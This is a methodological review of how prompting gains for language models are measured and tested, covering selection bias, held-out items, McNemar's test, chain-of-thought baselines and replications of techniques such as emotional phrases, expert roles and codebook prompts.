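Leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked the models again, and from this estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the top score of 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

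### Separate test items

A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of items, the development set, and measuring its accuracy on another, the test set. A prompt that won by luck on the development items is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the test items. In the example with ten equally good prompts, the winner's expected gain on the test items is zero, and McNemar's test again has its usual false positive rate.

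*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary because the researcher uses the development items' labels to choose a prompt, even though trying out prompts doesn't change the model's parameters.

A small test set can remove the bias but still give an imprecise estimate. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions from their 16-item loops on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. Holding out items also reduces statistical power. If a researcher sets aside half of BIG-Bench Hard for the final test, the minimum detectable difference rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points, assuming disagreement on 20% of items.

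Repeated splitting uses the items more efficiently. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the prompt search did not use. They split the pool at random, use one part to set each prompt's weight and measure accuracy on the other. They average the results over many splits.

The estimate describes this whole selection procedure, not a particular winning prompt. The weights are also nearly equal in the main experiments. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 60% and 50% get weights of about 52% and 48%. The result is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist and could understate what a user would get from the best prompt on it.

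### EmotionPrompt's 115%

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, proposed adding an emotional phrase, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt. They tested 11 phrases on six models and reported a relative improvement of 115% on 21 BIG-Bench tasks.

The scale runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for human experts. Li and colleagues report scores for prompts written by people and for prompts written by APE, an automatic prompt generator. They give both the average over the 11 phrases and the result with the best-scoring phrase:

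| Original prompts | No phrase | Average over phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4.4%) | 11.92 (+17.3%) |
| Written by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

The paper does not show how it calculated 115%, but that figure is the average of the two percentages in the last column. Both percentages depend on picking the best phrase using the same scores that the paper then reports.

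Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, criticised this as cherry-picking. Averaging over all the phrases, they calculated an improvement of 4.42% on BIG-Bench.

Selection explains only part of the difference between 115% and 4.42%. The 4.42% figure covers only the prompts written by people and leaves out APE's prompts, whose score more than doubled even when averaged over all the phrases. Averaging over the phrases for both kinds of prompt gives a mean improvement of about 61%. That figure is also misleading, because APE's prompts started barely above random guessing. Their rise from 2.39 to 5.20 is less than 3 points on a 100-point scale, and even with the phrases they scored only about half as well as the prompts written by people did without them.

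For the prompts written by people, the gain was 0.45 points on average and 1.76 points with the best phrase. Some phrases may be better than others, so part of the extra 1.3 points could be genuine. Testing the winning phrases on new items would have shown how much. Flan-T5-Large scored 4.66 without a phrase and 4.00 with the best one, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all the models. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) later reports a similar result: fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only slightly, and the effect varies with the task, the model and the emotion.

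### Testing only the questions that the old prompt got wrong

In *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning*, Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu (2025) improved a prompt by adding rules to correct common mistakes. Qwen3 4B first answered 497 questions about tables in financial reports. A program grouped similar wrong answers, and an expert wrote a rule for one of the largest groups. One rule told the model to give a "percentage change" in percent.

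Pándy and colleagues then reran the questions in the cluster with the new rule and applied the exact two-sided McNemar's test. The old prompt had failed all of these questions, so no answer could get worse and c had to be zero. The p-value therefore depends only on b, the number of corrected answers:

p = 2/2ᵇ

Five corrected answers give p = 0.0625, which is the paper's threshold for accepting a rule. The rule also had to correct at least half of the cluster.

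The p-value from this test can't be interpreted in the usual way. It is calculated as if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either prompt, but here every disagreement must favour the new one. If the model's answers vary at random between runs, rerunning the old prompt could correct five answers and produce the same p-value.

The test is also unable to detect harm to other questions. The paper's overall accuracies show what each rule did to the number of right answers on all 497 questions:

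| Rule | Corrected in its cluster | Net change on all questions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give percentage changes in percent | 20 of 22 | +23 | yes |
| Treat a "change in percentage" as a subtraction | 5 of 8 | +15 | yes |
| Subtract in a fixed order | 3 of 10 | −1 | no |
| Define a "year average" | 5 of 6 | +16 | yes |
| Use all relevant years in averages | 4 of 7 | −4 | no |
| Copy category names exactly | 2 of 7 | −8 | no |

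All three rejected rules corrected some answers in their clusters but lowered overall accuracy. The rule about using all relevant years corrected four answers in its cluster, but the total number of correct answers fell by four, a net loss of eight on the other questions. With one more corrected answer, the rule would have met the threshold and passed the test despite this loss.

Pándy and colleagues' formal criteria for accepting a rule cover only the cluster, but they also calculated overall accuracy after each change, which is a partial safeguard. Overall accuracy rose with all three accepted rules. However, they used the same 497 questions to find the errors, choose the rules and measure the final accuracy of 70.8%, with no held-out set. The accepted rules are sensible and would probably help with other questions about financial reports, but we can't tell from the paper how much of the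 10.9-point gain would remain on new questions, or whether the final prompt would still beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 66.3% on the same 497 questions.

### What counts as a direct answer?

The choice of baseline can also change a result. Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting against a direct answer, but models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks only for the answer. The baseline then already includes some of the benefit researchers are trying to measure.

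*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of baseline. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, the researchers write the opening of the answer for the model and stop it after 16 more tokens (a few words). Of the 20 published comparisons the paper examined, only four restricted the direct answer in some way.

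The main experiment tested 29 open-weight models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and 28 of them on BIG-Bench Hard. Each model answered every question under 24 variations in wording and layout, to reduce the influence of any single prompt. In the requested baseline, 32% to 43% of answers were longer than 16 tokens, depending on the benchmark. On the mathematics benchmarks, about two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning.

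For each pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more from chain-of-thought prompting. Switching the baseline changed the answer for about a fifth of the pairs (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Changing the wording and layout while keeping the same baseline changed it for only 4% to 8%. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its built-in reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one.

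A simple formula explains most of this difference. If w is the share of requested answers that are long, then

gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced baseline

This assumes that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested baseline, close to the 2.7 points they measured.

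The choice of baseline can even reverse the direction of an average effect. Showing the models five solved questions lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points with the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points with the forced one. The solved questions gave only final answers, and after seeing them the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning.

Strict answer matching can create gains in a similar way. The main analysis accepted only answers inside a box, the required format. On BIG-Bench Hard, five solved questions raised accuracy by 21.7 points in the requested baseline under this rule, but by only 1.4 points when right answers in the wrong format also counted. The solved questions had mostly taught the models to use the box, raising the share of replies in the required format from 56% to 99%. Scoring does not explain the reversals between pairs of models, because the baseline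 still reversed between 20% and 22% of pairs under the more lenient scoring.

The right baseline depends on how people will use the model. A company that will just ask for the answer should measure the gain over the requested baseline. To show the effect of using the wrong baseline, Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that could use chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models. If the team chose those models by their gains over the forced baseline but would otherwise have requested direct answers, it would lose an average of 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500.

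McNemar's test can't show which baseline is appropriate, because it only compares two given sets of answers. If a researcher tries two baselines and reports only the larger gain, readers can't see that selection. Ariel and colleagues recommend stating how the direct answers were obtained and what share were long.

### Choosing which comparisons to test

Some researchers test only their two best configurations against each other. This produces fewer false positives than testing the winner against a baseline, because the runner-up has usually been lucky too. With the ten equally good prompts, the expected gap between first and second place is about 1.1 points, and a two-sided test would find a significant difference between them about once in a thousand times. Even if two prompts were tied for best and the others were far behind, the false positive rate would be the usual 5%, or 10% with a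 one-sided test.

Testing the top two prompts against each other doesn't show whether either beats the baseline, and both scores are still too high. It also leaves out other configurations that may be just as good. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the two leaders from 11 other models. When they resampled the tasks, the third-placed model came first 26% of the time, almost as often as each of the leaders.

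Testing only the benchmarks that look promising is more dangerous. Suppose a prompt has no effect on any of 23 tasks, each with 250 items and disagreement on 20% of them. Its largest apparent gain will average about 5.5 points. If the researcher keeps only the tasks where accuracy rose, typically 11 or 12 of them, the average gain will be about 2.3 points, and a pooled McNemar's test on those tasks will typically give a p-value of about 0.007.

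Readers may not be able to tell whether such a selection took place. Vaugrante and colleagues note that a study of Re-Reading, a method that repeats the question in the prompt, tested GPT models on three types of reasoning but Llama 2 models only on arithmetic. They say such choices can raise concerns about cherry-picking. Computing costs could also explain the mismatch, so it doesn't show that anyone picked the benchmarks by their results. A list of every benchmark the researchers tried would help settle the question.

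### Exploration and confirmation

One solution is to name a primary test, the single comparison on which the main claim depends, and to label the others exploratory. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang chose one primary test among dozens to determine whether the Verify prompt changed how often o4-mini adopted false answers to 1,802 recent questions. With Verify, 251 answers changed to the false one and 5 changed away from it. They call all their other tests exploratory and do not correct them for multiple comparisons.

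The label is most useful if researchers choose the primary test in advance. Lai and Huang do not mention preregistration, and o4-mini was the only one of six models that adopted false answers more often on these questions. Readers therefore can't rule out that Lai and Huang chose the test after seeing the results. That hardly matters here, because a split of 251 to 5 would remain significant after correction for thousands of tests. Many exploratory results are also strong. In one table, 19 of 21 comparisons between prompts would pass a Bonferroni correction.

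Exploratory search is a legitimate way to find better prompts, and requiring significance at every step can make it less effective. When Hu and Tang's search loops accepted a new instruction only if it passed McNemar's test, the final instructions scored 7.4 points lower on TREC for one model and 12.3 points lower for another than when the loops accepted any apparent improvement. A researcher can instead search freely and then test the final prompt once on new items.

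New data can confirm some exploratory findings and overturn others. In Hu and Tang's first experiments, loops with few selection items lowered accuracy on Banking77. They then registered their hypotheses and repeated the study with new items and random seeds. The loss did not recur, but larger selection sets again reduced the overstatement, and the reduction was significant in three of four settings. Ariel and colleagues set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had analysed the other three. The choice of baseline again reversed 21% of pairs, but their correction based on long answers did not work there.

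The confirmation set also has to be large enough to detect the true gain, which is probably smaller than the gain measured on the development items. Suppose a prompt gains 6 points on the development items, with disagreement on 20% of them. A researcher who assumes the true gain is also 6 points would plan a test with about 440 new items. If the true gain is 3 points, that test would detect it only 29% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,740 items.

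## Do published prompting gains survive retesting?

Some published gains survive retesting, mainly on particular kinds of task. Later studies have repeatedly found that step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics, and that definitions and worked examples help when a task uses unfamiliar categories. Polite wording, expert roles and layout changes usually have small average effects, and where the effects are large, they often differ between models or questions.

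### A replication from 2024

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues retested five techniques. The first adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question, the second adds an expert role for the model, and the third adds an emotional phrase. The fourth, Re-Reading, repeats the question. The fifth describes the user as very educated or very uneducated, because an earlier study had suggested that models give worse answers to people who seem unable to check them.

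They hand-picked 150 error-free questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, 750 in total. Six models answered all of them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

"Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by about 0% across all models and benchmarks (p = 0.8), whereas the 2022 study that introduced the sentence reported an average improvement of about 36%. Expert roles, emotional phrases and user descriptions changed accuracy by about a point, and none of these changes was significant. Re-Reading significantly improved accuracy for both Llama 3 models but for none of the other four.

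The baseline prompt may explain much of the result for step-by-step reasoning. It told the model to write its final answer after a marker, which left room to reason first. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the extra sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning and 931 with it. The experiment therefore shows that the sentence adds little when models can reason anyway, but it does not show that reasoning is useless. The 2026 baseline study described earlier found that the measured gain can change greatly depending on whether the baseline allows reasoning.

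### An unpaired test on paired answers

Vaugrante and colleagues report chi-squared statistics without naming the version of the test, but readers can work it out from one of the results. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3-70B by 11.33 points, or 17 of 150 questions, and the published statistic for this drop is 4.47.

McNemar's test can't give 4.47 here. With a difference of 17, the number of disagreements, n, must be odd. The uncorrected statistic, 17²/n, is 4.59 for 63 disagreements and 4.45 for 65, and the corrected statistic, 16²/n, is 4.49 for 57 and 4.34 for 59. But a chi-squared test for two independent samples, with a continuity correction, gives 4.47 if the model got 120 questions right without the sentence and 103 with it. The reported value evidently comes from a test that assumes the two sets of answers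 were to different questions.

Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test too cautious, so the significant results for Re-Reading should remain significant in a paired test. With test statistics of 13.1 and 19.4, they would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 combinations of model and prompt.

The null results on single benchmarks are less certain. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3-70B answered 13 more of the 150 questions correctly with the step-by-step sentence, and the published p-value was 0.14. If the two prompts' results differed on 31 questions, the split would be 22–9 and the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.03. If they differed on many more, the gain would not be significant, and the published results don't show which is the case.

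Pairing matters much less for the overall result, which comes from 4,500 pairs of answers. Even with the unpaired formula, a 95% interval extends only about two points either way. Accounting for all six models having answered the same questions would widen it somewhat, but a large average gain is still very unlikely.

The failure to replicate Re-Reading on GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence. The original study reported an average gain of 2.7 points on GPT models. With 750 items and disagreement on 10% of them, the minimum detectable difference is 3.2 points. The replication could therefore easily have missed a gain of that original size on a single model.

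### Step-by-step reasoning helps with calculation

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined which tasks chain-of-thought prompting helps with. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of a system through a series of steps, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

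An average of published results can be biased, since researchers may be more likely to publish gains. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but were small or absent on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

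They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mostly with carrying out the calculations, and models did even better when they wrote a formal plan and left the solving to a separate program.

These findings are compatible with the 2024 replication. Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately in the direct condition and checked that the answer came early in the reply, so their baseline contained much less reasoning.

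An early study of BIG-Bench Hard already showed the difference between tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) gave the model Codex three kinds of prompt on all 23 tasks: direct questions, three solved examples with valid reasoning, and the same examples with nonsensical reasoning but correct final answers. One invalid example reasoned that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

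Prompts with valid reasoning had the highest average accuracy, followed closely by prompts with invalid reasoning, with direct questions last. No prompt was best on every task. Codex's high average with chain of thought came from large gains on algorithmic tasks, despite small gains or losses on language tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran no significance test, and their claim that the two kinds of reasoning produce similar gains would need a margin, like any claim of non-inferiority. With disagreement on 20% of items, a tie over the whole suite would be consistent with a loss of up to about 1.1 points, and a tie on one 250-item task with a loss of up to 5.5. The experiment could therefore support near-equality on average, but not on each task.

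Mathematics also stands out in very small models. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models with children aged 5 to 12, trying many prompts before choosing one. Chain of thought raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics from 29.6% to 57.0%, but lowered it on vocabulary from 71.8% to 48.2%. Part of the harm occurred because small models often used up their word limit before giving a readable answer.

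### Definitions and examples

The clearest gains on recent models come from prompts that supply information the model lacks. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested whether codebooks, the written guides that human annotators follow to label text, also work as prompts. The texts were messages from economics experiments. One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise. The other two were to rate the level of strategic thinking in messages from a voting game and from coordination games.

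They tested two sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5. An answer counted as right if it matched a label on which two human annotators had agreed. These are the results for the two larger models:

| Model and prompt | Promises (1,494 items) | Voting game (493) | Coordination games (851) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, one-line definitions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT 5.4, full codebook text | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
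| GPT 5.4, text and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, one-line definitions | 70.5% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, full codebook text | 66.2% | 83.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, text and examples | 86.7% | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The full text helped a great deal with strategic thinking, which the codebooks define in technical terms, but little with promises. It even lowered Qwen's accuracy on promises by 4.3 points. The two accuracies alone imply a two-sided McNemar p-value of at most about 0.04 for this loss. Adding the codebook's worked examples more than reversed the loss.

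Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test throughout and counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant. This threshold limits false positives in a study with more than a thousand combinations of model, task and prompt, but it also reduces power. When two prompts disagree on 10% of items, the threshold raises the minimum detectable difference on the coordination games from 3.0 points to 4.5. The largest gains in the table are far above that, but the study could have missed effects of a few points in some of the comparisons it reports as null.

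Turning on GPT 5.4's built-in reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy once the prompt contained the full text. The changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points on the three tasks.

Examples also look more useful in the October 2026 comparison by Krazius and colleagues than its significance tests suggest. They ran ten configurations of four techniques on six sets of 200 questions, but tested for significance only between the best configuration and the runner-up. They did not test the difference from zero-shot prompting, which matters more to someone deciding whether to add examples.

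On the elementary mathematics set, zero-shot prompting scored 54.5%. The best configuration, which retrieved five similar solved examples for each question from a pool of 300, scored 66.0%. The difference is 23 questions, so McNemar's test would be significant unless one prompt was right and the other wrong on more than 137 of the 200 questions. With a Bonferroni correction for comparing all nine alternatives with zero-shot prompting, the limit would be 67.

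Over all six sets, retrieval raised the number of right answers from 894 to 940 out of 1,200, an average gain of 3.8 points. The published accuracies allow the two methods to disagree on at most 566 questions, which would give a two-sided p-value of 0.053. Fewer disagreements would give a smaller p-value. But retrieval scored 2.5 points lower than zero-shot prompting on BoolQ, where each question comes with the passage needed to answer it. That loss is five questions and could easily be chance. The automatically optimised prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, slightly below the zero-shot average of 74.5%.

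### Polite words and expert roles

Changing a prompt's wording can have large effects on individual questions but almost none on the average. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

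The choice between these two openings changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, but don't correct for having picked them from 198 questions. Seventeen of the 20 would survive a Bonferroni correction, so most are too large to be due to chance. Yet together the 20 differences would change accuracy over the whole benchmark by only 0.4 points.

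The repeated runs show how each wording affects a particular question, but not whether politeness caused the effect, since some other small change might have done the same. They also don't provide a way to predict which opening will suit a new question.

Meincke and colleagues compared prompts across the whole benchmark with a paired permutation test. They ran each question 100 times and used three thresholds for a pass, which were correct answers in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 runs. At the 51-run threshold, GPT-4o-mini passed 6.6 percentage points more of the questions with "Please" than with "I order" (p = 0.006). That advantage did not recur in GPT-4o, a model from the same family, which passed 4.0 points more with "I order" (p = 0.065).

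The measured effect of a prompt change also depends on the threshold for counting a question as correct. Removing the instruction about how to format the answer lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share by 12.1 points. At the 51-run threshold, neither model showed a significant difference. The instruction seems to have made right answers more consistent without much effect on which questions the models could usually answer.

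Expert roles have a similarly weak record on text questions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) includes a table of published gains and null results. Role-play prompting raised accuracy on the algebra benchmark AQuA from 53.5% to 63.8%, but expert roles made no significant difference on 2,410 MMLU questions and left accuracy on GPQA Diamond at about 30%. The table draws on studies with different models and prompts, so it can't show whether the AQuA gain would replicate. In the codebook study, a role alone never had a significant effect when the prompt contained the full text.

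The effects were much larger for some models that process images. On matrix reasoning, where the task is to complete a pattern of images, an expert role combined with a clearer layout raised InternVL 8B's accuracy from 44.3% to 57.0%, while an expert prompt lowered InternVL 2B's from 38.0% to 17.7%. Tan and colleagues describe these as the same prompt, but their results table shows that they differed.

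They report no paired test of these changes. The percentages fit a set of 79 items, which would mean a gain of 10 items and a loss of 16. The gain would be significant only if the prompts disagreed on at most 26 items. The loss would be significant however many items they disagreed on (p ≤ 0.016), although this p-value isn't corrected for choosing the worst of many prompts. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 17.7% suggests that some replies were unreadable.

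### Layout, urgency and combined instructions

Layout matters less when the rest of the prompt is informative. Çelebi and Penczynski compared a layout of headings and bullet points against four others. When the prompts contained one-line definitions, 12 of 48 comparisons showed significant differences, eight of them gains and four losses. When the prompts contained the full codebook text, only two of 48 did, one gain and one loss.

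Real prompts often combine several such choices. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three at once: the output format (none, JSON or XML), the role (none, developer or expert developer) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Five OpenAI models attempted 164 programming problems with all 27 combinations.

For each prompt that combined a format, a role and an urgent message, they predicted the score by adding the three separate effects to the baseline. The difference between the actual score and this prediction is

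interaction = Y_combined − Y_format − Y_role − Y_urgency + 2 × Y_baseline

where each Y is a score. The average interaction was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that combined instructions harm the GPT-4o family and not the GPT-4.1 family.

"Harm" here means scoring below the formula's prediction. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2% instead of the predicted 85.4%, but that was only one problem below its baseline of 73.8%. Six of GPT-4o-mini's eight combined prompts beat the baseline, and none of GPT-4o's fell below it.

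The formula also counts the baseline twice. If GPT-4o-mini's baseline score happened to be two points too low, all eight interactions would be four points too low. Eight negative interactions are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent negative results would be.

The paper's McNemar tests compare two prompts rather than test the interaction. For GPT-4o-mini, the best single instruction beat the worst combination by 16 problems. The published odds ratio of 3.67 implies a 22–6 split among the problems that only one of the two prompts solved, with p = 0.004. But there were 48 ways to pair a single instruction with a combination of three, and a Bonferroni correction for all 48 would raise the p-value to about 0.18.

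The result for GPT-4o is stronger. It scored 87.8% with moderate urgency alone and 75.0% with JSON and a developer role. It solved 25 problems only with the first prompt and 4 only with the second, a difference that would remain significant after correction for all 351 pairs of prompts. To test the interaction itself, a researcher could calculate the formula for each problem and apply the paired bootstrap to the results.

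Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.5, on five programming tasks. They wrote each task in nine styles and ran every prompt nine times, for 405 runs. Style had a significant effect on two tasks after Holm's correction, according to a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of several groups at once.

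On one of them, an olympiad problem, a prompt that presented the task as a competition averaged 79.4 points out of 100, and one written as a lesson averaged 57.7. On the other, which measured program speed, the effect may have come from the equipment, because Alarifi and Alam tested the programs in a fixed order on a fanless laptop, and later ones tended to run more slowly.

Their sample consists of repeated runs on the same five tasks, so the results apply to those tasks and not to programming problems in general. Each style also had only one prompt per task, and a different prompt in the competitive style might not have done as well.

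### Retired models

Researchers can no longer check some of these results on the original models. OpenAI has withdrawn Codex, the only model in the study of invalid reasoning, and InstructGPT, the main model in the Self-ICL paper. Google and Anthropic have retired two of the six models in the 2024 replication, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

The results on codebooks and programming styles come from 2026 models, but most of the evidence on adding "Let's think step by step" comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, many of which did not reason at length unless prompted to. The Re-Reading gains also come from older models, but Meta published the weights of both Llama 3 models, so researchers can still repeat that comparison and report b and c.
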